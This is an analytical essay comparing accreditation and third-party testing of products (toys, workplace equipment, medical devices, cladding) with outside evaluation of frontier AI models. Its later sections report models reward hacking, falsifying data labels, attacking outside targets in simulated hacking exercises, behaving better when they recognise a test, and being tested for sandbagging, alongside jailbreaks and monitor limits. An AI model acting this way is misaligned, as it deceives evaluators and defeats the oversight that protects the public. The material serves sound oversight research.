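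| | CPSC: children's products | OSHA: workplace equipment | EU: medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the assessor's competence | An accreditation body, after which CPSC reviews an application | OSHA | A national authority, with a joint team of European experts |
| Can a manufacturer own the assessor? | Yes, with safeguards | No | No |
| Who certifies the product | The manufacturer or importer, using the laboratory's results | The laboratory | The notified body |
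| Checks on the assessor | Reassessment by the accreditation body, and a CPSC review at least every two years | Audits, and an initial recognition period of five years | Assessment by the national authority at least once a year |
| Checks on production | Periodic retests that the manufacturer arranges | Factory inspections by the laboratory | Audits by the notified body, some of them unannounced |

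CPSC accepts three kinds of laboratory, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the types of third party conformity assessment bodies?* calls independent, firewalled and governmental. All need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory needs firewalled status to test the products of a manufacturer that owns at least 10% of it, shares a parent company with it, or has the power to appoint one of its directors or set its staff's pay, whether or not the manufacturer uses that power.

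To accept a firewalled laboratory, CPSC must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must train its staff every year to resist pressure from the owner. It must also report any attempt at undue influence to CPSC immediately and let employees report allegations in confidence. A large toy company can therefore keep its own laboratory, whose staff may know the products better than outsiders would. However, the safeguards depend on employees being willing to report their employer.

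The threshold for governmental laboratories is lower. A laboratory counts as governmental if a government owns at least one per cent of it or if any of its managers or technical staff is a government employee. This matters because many toys come from countries where the state owns laboratories and may also control exports. CPSC must find, among other things, that manufacturers can choose a different laboratory where practicable and that officials give the government laboratory's results no extra weight. If the same government has a stake in the manufacturer, the laboratory also needs firewalled status.

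After accepting a laboratory, CPSC mostly reviews paperwork. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the laboratory must resubmit its registration form and supporting documents at least every two years, while the accreditation body examines its technical work. If the accreditation body suspends a relevant part of the accreditation, the laboratory must tell CPSC within five business days. The commission can withdraw its acceptance if a manufacturer or government has exerted undue influence on the laboratory (Code of Federal Regulations, *What are the grounds for withdrawal of CPSC acceptance?*). This division of labour takes few agency resources, but CPSC depends on the accreditation bodies to notice bad testing.

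OSHA's rules originally named only two organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, as approved testers. In 1988 OSHA removed the names and created a procedure for any qualified organisation to become a "nationally recognized testing laboratory".

The applicant pays the full cost of OSHA's review, and the agency inspects the applicant's facilities where necessary. OSHA then publishes a preliminary finding and allows at least 30 days for public comment, so a competitor or a worker can challenge the application before the final decision. A recognised laboratory must be completely independent of the manufacturers and sellers of the equipment it tests, and of the employers who must use approved equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* also requires it to inspect factory production and monitor the use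 of its mark. OSHA's laboratories therefore follow a product for much longer than CPSC's, whose work can end when they deliver a test report.

Revoking a laboratory's recognition takes time. OSHA must first give the laboratory a chance to correct the problem, and the laboratory can then ask for a hearing before a judge, where OSHA has to prove its case. These protections are reasonable for a business that could lose its livelihood, but a laboratory whose work is in doubt may continue to approve equipment during the process. OSHA does sometimes revoke recognition, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

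In the EU, a product-testing body applies to the authority in its own country, which checks the body's competence and independence and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. For many products, accreditation is the usual evidence of both. The other governments have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it isn't. Once notified, the body can work for manufacturers from anywhere, so a weak authority in one country could expose patients or consumers across the EU to unsafe products.

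For medical devices, the EU responded to that danger by adding European experts to the national assessment, including the site visit. Notified bodies also do more than testing laboratories. They examine the manufacturer's quality system, technical documents and clinical evidence, and they can refuse the certificate that some devices legally need before they can be sold.

### Capacity

A testing requirement can keep safe products off the market if there are too few accredited assessors. CPSC checked for such a shortage when it drafted its e-bike battery rule. It found at least 34 laboratories accredited for UL 2271 (separate battery packs), 11 for UL 2272 (e-scooters and similar devices) and 21 for UL 2849 (e-bikes), and concluded that a shortage was unlikely.

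That is probably right for the proposal as written, because only children's products would need a third-party test. The counts are less informative about a rule covering every product, because one laboratory may appear in all three and the counts don't measure how many products a laboratory can handle. If testing a battery takes 11 weeks, the 34 laboratories can finish about 800 a year if each can work on five at a time, but only about 320 if each can work on two. A regulator would need to compare such figures with the number of models awaiting approval, including those that fail and are resubmitted.

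The EU had too few notified bodies to certify medical devices promptly after a stricter regulation took full effect in May 2021. Existing bodies had to qualify again, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already in use as well as for new ones. Only about 20 bodies had qualified by the start date, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. The trade association MedTech Europe put the average wait that year at 13 to 18 months.

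In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices because hospitals risked losing devices they had used for years. The highest-risk devices now have until the end of 2027 and others until the end of 2028, provided the manufacturer applied to a notified body by May 2024. The number of notified bodies has since grown to about 50, but the delay means some devices will stay on sale under the weaker rules for more than seven years after the new rules took effect.

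The main mistake was to make demand for assessors rise sharply while supply fell. Staggered deadlines, starting with the riskiest devices, would have spread out the work. Regulators can also wait until assessors are available before enforcing a requirement. The US law on children's products partly does this. Its duty to use a laboratory starts more than 90 days after CPSC publishes the accreditation requirements for a rule, but the law doesn't guarantee that enough laboratories will have qualified by then. Making accreditation easier would add capacity faster, but it would also let in incompetent laboratories.

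### Methods that laboratories can repeat

Accreditation presupposes a method that gives much the same result whichever competent laboratory uses it. Statisticians separate the variation within one laboratory from the variation between laboratories. If the two are independent, the total standard deviation for a single result is

s(total) = √(s(within)² + s(between)²)

Suppose lead results have a standard deviation of 3 ppm within a laboratory and 4 ppm between laboratories. The combined standard deviation is 5 ppm, so a part that really contains 95 ppm will exceed the 100 ppm limit in about one test in six. If the standard deviation between laboratories were 20 ppm instead, the same part would fail about two times in five. The result would then depend heavily on the choice of laboratory, and a manufacturer could choose one that tends to report low results.

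Agreement between laboratories doesn't prove that a test method works, because a hundred of them could X-ray the same plated part, get almost identical readings and all miss the lead under the plating. Someone therefore has to establish that the method measures what it is meant to measure, and accreditation bodies need experts who can recognise when it doesn't.

The system has some room for methods that change. Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body can grant a "flexible scope", which allows a laboratory to alter its methods within the competence the body has already confirmed. OSHA can likewise approve an unusual test standard if it finds that the standard provides adequate safety. But laboratories still have to validate each new method and compare their results again after a substantial change. AI evaluators often replace their tests every few months, so a method may be obsolete before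 laboratories finish these checks.

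## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Accreditation is good evidence that an assessor can do the work properly, but weaker evidence that it will reject a paying customer's product. In most product-testing regimes, the maker chooses the assessor and pays its fees. An e-bike company that thinks one laboratory is too strict can take its next model to another.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an assessor finds that a client's product does not meet the standard. Passing it anyway is profitable if

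F > p × L

where F is the profit from future work that the assessor would lose by refusing, p is the chance that someone discovers the false pass, and L is what the assessor would then lose, including fines, damages and perhaps its accreditation.

A laboratory that makes $50,000 a year from one client and expects to keep it for six years has an F of $300,000. Losing its accreditation would cost it $5 million (L). If the regulator catches 2% of false passes, the expected loss is $100,000, which is less than F, so the laboratory gains by being lenient. At 20%, the expected loss rises to $1 million and the laboratory is better off being honest. The break-even rate is 6%. If L were only $200,000, the laboratory would gain from leniency even if it were certain to be caught, so frequent checks achieve little when the penalty is small.

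Cheating for several clients makes the problem worse. If the laboratory gives false passes to ten such clients, it protects $3 million in profit. With a 2% chance of detection each time, it has about an 18% chance of being caught at least once. But it can lose its accreditation only once, so its expected loss is about $915,000.

The formula leaves out professional conscience, which restrains many assessors, and unconscious bias in the client's favour. It does show that reformers can lower F, raise p or raise L. An experiment in India did all three at once.

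### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of these factories choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator to see whether a different arrangement would produce more accurate reports. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

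Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's, and repeated 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

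Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

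The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where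 it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group received all the changes. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. A randomly assigned auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

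The bonus began a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, although something else might have changed at the same time. The bonus was probably not enough by itself to make auditors take the measurements. The researchers estimated that taking them cost an auditor about $520 more than skipping them, while the difference between the highest and lowest rates of pay was only $350. Auditors who did the work presumably also cared about keeping their place in the scheme or their licence.

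The experiment ran for only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had lasted longer. Still, it is unusually good evidence that the same auditors behave differently when someone else chooses, pays and checks them.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe. EU law required a notified body to assess the implants' design and the company's quality system, and let the manufacturer choose the body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2010, French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone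 that did not meet quality standards.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany and later had them removed, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required TÜV Rheinland to do.

The Court of Justice found that a notified body could make unannounced visits, order tests and demand any information it needed, but had no general duty to do so. It had to take all necessary steps only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. An assessor that never looks at invoices or implants is unlikely to find such evidence.

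The clearest fault was therefore in what the assessor was required to do. TÜV Rheinland had the legal powers to look further, so access was not the main problem. PIP could choose its certifier, which gave TÜV Rheinland a reason to avoid intrusive checks, but the court did not find that this was why it made none. The court also did not consider how well the German authorities had supervised TÜV Rheinland.

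Weak liability may have added to the problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a press release on the ruling, says that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law decides whether patients can claim damages from them. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had until then rejected such claims. Where patients cannot recover damages, L is smaller. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices did fix the gap in the certifier's duty, by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

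### Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the outside through recently installed cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Arconic made the panels, and another firm folded them into box-like "cassettes" for the tower.

Arconic marketed the panels in the UK with a certificate that the British Board of Agrément (BBA) issued in January 2008. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support the panels' use. By 2005 Arconic had test results showing that the panels burned much more dangerously as cassettes than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this danger from the market.

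Celotex, which made the insulation behind the panels, had a wall containing the product tested in 2014 at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory. The first wall failed. Celotex then added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards to a second wall, which passed. BRE left the boards out of its report, so readers could not tell that the result depended on them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that BRE was complicit in Celotex's strategy to mislead the market.

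Lack of access was part of the problem with the panels, because Arconic withheld results that the BBA needed. But the inquiry also criticised the BBA's competence and found that it had not managed the conflict between keeping customers and examining their products rigorously. BRE had access to the insulation test, which took place on its own premises. Its failures were in its conduct and its relationship with a customer.

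UKAS, the accreditation body responsible for monitoring the BBA and BRE, did not examine their work rigorously enough and relied too much on their candour. Both organisations still depended on manufacturers for business, and accreditation did not offset that dependence with effective checks.

The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* reads this as a call to replace third-party certification with state certification, and blames the commercial pressures that BRE faced after its privatisation in 1997. The government declined in 2025 to give the regulator that job, because a body that both certified products and policed the market would also have a conflict of interest. If the regulator certified a dangerous product, for example, it would have to investigate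 its own mistake.

### The same incentive in AI

AI developers mostly choose their own outside assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Most of the funding comes from philanthropy and from AI companies.

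An assessor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. Most AI assessors need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer might respond to a critical report by refusing them access to its next model. A small research group may value that access more than a fee, because its reputation and grants depend on it.

The other terms are also unfavourable. Outsiders often cannot repeat a test because they lack the same model version, settings or prompts, so p is low. An AI assessor usually has no licence to lose, so L is mainly its reputation. All this gives AI assessors a motive to soften their findings, but nobody has measured how often they do so, the way Duflo and colleagues did for auditors in Gujarat.

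### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit audit firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. Those developers could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would not need to please a developer to win their next assignment.

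This closely resembles two of the changes in Gujarat, random assignment and central payment. The clearinghouse would also need something like Gujarat's re-checks, or an auditor could collect its fee for a superficial job. Re-checks are harder for AI than for pollution. If an engineering college measures three times as much pollution as an auditor did ten days earlier, the auditor's measurement is suspect. But if two teams disagree about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, one team may simply have found better prompts. The clearinghouse could address some of this problem by requiring developers to preserve the tested version and auditors to keep full logs, so that a second team could repeat the original test exactly before trying its own.

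The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that provides a large share of the budget can threaten to leave. If one company paid 40% of the clearinghouse's fees, the pressure to be lenient would move from the auditor to the clearinghouse. Participation is a problem even in compulsory schemes. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they did not submit an audit, yet about three in ten submitted none in a given year. Some had closed or were not eligible, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. Legal protection for developers that take part might attract more of them, but it would weaken the legal claims of people the models harm.

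The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing, partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and whoever controlled it would decide which auditors got work. A published rule for assignments, such as a random draw among qualified firms without conflicts of interest, would leave officials less room to favour a company.

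### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues use "auditee pays" to mean that the assessed company funds the audit. They warn that this can lead to rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts. The table gives the alternatives they list, with a reason for and against each.

| Who pays | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about losses they would have to cover |
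| A pool run by a regulator | No developer controls an auditor's fee | Political pressure on the regulator can reach the auditors |
| An industry-wide levy | Every developer contributes, so none can withdraw its share | An industry body that runs the levy may favour its members |
| Business customers | They want the model to work as promised | They may care little about harm to outsiders |

Brundage and colleagues think funding from insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have more reason than developers to want an accurate assessment. This is convincing for ordinary losses, such as when a faulty AI system damages a customer's business, but less so for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between them.

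A compulsory levy looks more promising for severe risks. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute at £66 million. They do not recommend any one arrangement, because so little evidence exists on how the alternatives perform. Gujarat is one of the few places where researchers have tested central payment, and they tested it together with other changes.

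### Financial ties and rotation

Some remedies would still let the developer hire the assessor but would limit its influence. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors. A waiting period would make an assessor's employee less likely to go easy on a company in the hope of getting a job there.

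Banning assessors from selling consulting to the companies they assess removes only part of their incentive to please those companies. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A ban on consulting would have removed just over half of this income, but Andersen would still have risked losing $25 million by upsetting Enron.

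Rotation shortens the relationship between assessor and client. In the earlier example, a three-year limit would halve F to $150,000 and lower the break-even chance of detection from 6% to 3%. But an assessor can still use a reputation for leniency to win other clients. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common.

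Rotation also wastes knowledge, because an assessor may need months to understand a developer's systems and a new one would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason. A fixed term of several years, with an assessor the developer can neither choose nor keep on, would preserve some of that knowledge without giving the assessor a renewal to compete for.

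Standard terms matter because a developer can also influence a result by limiting what the assessor tests. An assessor might honestly report that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests without having been asked to test the version that can run code. Legal requirements can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might use a favourable report on a minor risk to deflect questions about a serious one.

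### Expertise and the shortage of assessors

Developers can reply, with good reason, that they know their own models best and that an assigned assessor may lack the skill to test them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outside assessors have far less computing power, staff and specialised software than developers. Even an assessor with no conflict of interest can miss a dangerous capability through incompetence.

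A developer's staff can explain the model, help set up tests and point out errors without choosing the assessor or controlling its conclusions. The aircraft industry shows the danger of giving them that control. American regulators let Boeing's employees certify much of its work, including 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two crashes of that model killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees responsible for certification reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

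The shortage of assessors is a harder objection. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. They put the staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, at 21 to 50, and that of Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, at 15 to 20. If only two organisations can properly test for a particular risk, and one has a conflict of interest, the assessor cannot be chosen by lot. Long waiting periods would also shrink the supply of experts by keeping out many who could otherwise move from developers to assessors.

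A shortage of assessors also weakens penalties. A regulator that can credibly threaten to ban one of 30 battery laboratories will hesitate to ban one of two organisations that can test for bioweapons risks, because that might leave nobody to do the work. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it could use, partly because it paid them enough to do the job properly. Steady funding could also attract more people to AI assessment, although training them would take time. Until then, a regulator could assign assessors for the few risks that at least two or three organisations are qualified to assess, and pay for new teams to train alongside them.

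## What a frontier AI model would be tested against

Even a skilled, independent assessor needs a standard to test against. UL 2849 specifies how a laboratory tests an e-bike, under what conditions, and which results count as a failure. No such document exists for frontier models. Developers and outside evaluators choose from a changing collection of evaluations, and the developer decides what the results mean for a release.

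### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Tests of a model's capability, behaviour and safeguards can produce different results. A model might be able to explain how to make a virus more dangerous and never do so unprompted, but still explain it to a user who words the request cleverly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in September, includes tests of all three.

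To test capability, OpenAI used 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written by specialists for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and gives four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among experts. Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI regards this kind of troubleshooting as one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. The test does not show whether a novice with Astra's help would succeed in a real laboratory.

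The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack outside targets during simulated hacking exercises. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. Changing the wording to rule out internet access more explicitly cut this to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), so a standard for this behaviour would have to specify the instructions as precisely as a battery standard specifies the charging voltage.

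SecureBio tested the safeguards by sending a protected version of Astra a mix of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful ones, compared with 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Judging the safeguards requires both figures, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful requests. Astra still answered about one harmful request in six, but these answers may differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

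The AI Security Institute has described four methods that evaluators can use for such tests, alone or together.

| Method | What evaluators do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | Put many questions to the model and grade the answers by computer | Unlike real use, and grading can go wrong |
| Agent tasks | Give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps | Narrow tasks are easy to score but less realistic |
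| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Labour-intensive, so it covers fewer areas |
| Human uplift studies | Compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine | Too slow to run for every risk |

Uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm people worry about. The institute uses them to work out what level of ability should cause concern, so that it can check for that level with cheaper automated tests.

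### Elicitation

Unlike a battery's test result, a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out the model's full ability. The institute's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and connecting it to software tools. The institute keeps the tasks used for this tuning separate from the ones it scores, because otherwise the tuning would inflate the result.

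OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explains why the setup now matters so much. Evaluators used to ask a model a question and grade the answer. Current models work through long tasks with the help of a "harness", the surrounding software that gives them tools, keeps track of their progress and lets them retry after a mistake. A model that never finishes a long task with a simple harness may finish it with a good one. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important parts stayed available.

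The computing budget has a similar effect. OpenAI cites a hacking evaluation in which the AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A laboratory that stopped at 10 million tokens would have had a correct score for that budget but underestimated what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound.

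It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If attempts are independent, and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is c ÷ p. At $50 per attempt, a model that succeeds only 2% of the time would cost an attacker who can keep trying about $2,500 per success on average, which is cheap for a serious cyberattack.

The scoring rules can change the verdict too. METR measures a task's length by how long a human would need to do it, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

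Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI set a threshold of 80% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% when they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. An assessor who counted refusals as wrong would have put the same model below the threshold. A lead reading close to the legal limit presents the same difficulty, but here the two rules give results 27 points apart.

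Evaluators sometimes test a different model from the one they intended to test. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards kept flagged prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, a different model answered them, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they had opted to send flagged prompts to the other model. Two evaluators could therefore run the same questions on "Claude Fable 5" and measure different things.

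All this makes it hard to write a test method that laboratories can repeat, because a repeatable test needs a fixed setup and full elicitation requires adapting the setup to each model. OpenAI handles this conflict by matching the setup to the claim being tested. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models is better should use the same tasks, budget and harness, or the same set of harnesses, for both. One who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker should use the strongest setup that attacker could plausibly build. The second question matters more for approval before release, so a standard would probably have to specify a minimum effort and let assessors go beyond it. But more skilled assessors would then find more problems, which would give developers a reason to prefer less skilled ones.

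### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1%. This means a model that fails once in every hundred uses would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials.

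Small tests easily miss rare behaviour. OpenAI reports an experiment by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the falsification 84% of the time.

OpenAI also ran a much larger test, in which Astra used simulated tools to carry out the last step of 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff's use of its coding tool. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning an action that forms part of a broader harmful plan. Astra received no 4s, so the upper bound on the rate of such actions is about 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000. If users gave the model 10 million such tasks a day, that bound would allow about 550 of these actions daily, or 1,100 if the monitor caught only half of them. Even with a perfect monitor, OpenAI would need 3 million trials without a 4 to lower the bound to one in a million.

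The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator makes 300 prompts by rewording 30, and the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, there are only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is about 10%. OpenAI warns that its employees' coding tasks differ from what outside customers do. People also use models in unusual ways that no evaluator has thought of, and a record of past tasks contains few of these uses.

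Attackers are a bigger problem, because they look for prompts that work, then reuse and share them. OpenAI tested its models on hostile biology prompts written by automated attackers that it had instructed to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk set, while Astra refused 97.3%. Part of that gap reflects better training, but the attackers had practised on Astra's predecessors, and an attacker who practised on Astra might do better.

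A single weakness can be enough to defeat a model's safeguards. According to OpenAI, experts at the AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a method that got harmful answers to all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. Without the jailbreak, the model might have refused a thousand harmful requests in a row. A report on safeguards is therefore more informative if it describes how long skilled attackers tried, what resources they had and what they found than if it gives a failure rate.

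People trust a battery's type test because engineers understand why batteries burn, not because the test includes many trials. If a laboratory crushes five packs and none catches fire, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%. But engineers can make the test harsher than normal use, and a pack that survives a strong crushing force will almost certainly survive a weaker one. Packs of the same design also behave alike, apart from the occasional manufacturing defect.

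Every copy of an AI model's weights is identical, so testing one copy is enough. But people ask the model to do many different things, and no theory connects its behavior on one request with its behavior on another, as physics connects the effects of a strong force with those of a weak one. A model that withstands an elaborate attack may fail against a simple one. Evaluators do make tests deliberately hard, but passing a hard test is much weaker evidence about easier cases than it is for a physical product.

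### Models that recognise tests

Current models can often tell when they are being tested, and some then behave differently, whereas an e-bike battery behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a hallway. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found signs of this recognition in the written reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 showed such signs in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Because of this recognition, and because it had little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour either way.

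Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task with a planted shortcut. The model cheated 34% of the time, but 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, they suggest that a low rate of cheating in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary work.

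Anthropic has looked for signs that its models recognize tests, both in their internals and in their written reasoning. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company linked a model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The criticism is fair because a reader cannot correct a result without knowing the direction of the error.

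A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching will look safer than it is. A model may also attack a target because it recognises the simulation and knows the target is fake, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute could not rule this out for Astra's attacks in the hacking exercises and was running further experiments. In a capability test, a model might deliberately do badly, which is called "sandbagging". Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead the developer to block its release, and the model still answered correctly.

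Evaluators have several imperfect ways to allow for a model recognizing that it is being tested. They can make the test more realistic. When another model had to pick the real version from pairs of real and simulated coding tasks, it chose OpenAI's simulation 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning, run the test with and without hints that it is a test, or discard the trials in which the model shows that it recognized the test. When OpenAI discarded those trials, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all trials. This gives some reassurance that recognition did not produce the improvement.

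If a model recognises half of 300 clean trials as tests, a cautious evaluator has to discard those and can count only the other 150, which doubles the upper bound to 2%. The model may also recognise some tests without saying so in its written reasoning, so even 2% could be too low.

### Thresholds and the missing pass mark

If a battery catches fire in a UL test, the certifier refuses it, but a model that crosses a developer's threshold can still go on sale. The developer's safety framework usually calls for stronger safeguards instead. Astra crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk and its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and OpenAI released it after adding safeguards that its leadership judged sufficient. That judgement is the nearest thing to a pass mark, and OpenAI does not publish a number for it.

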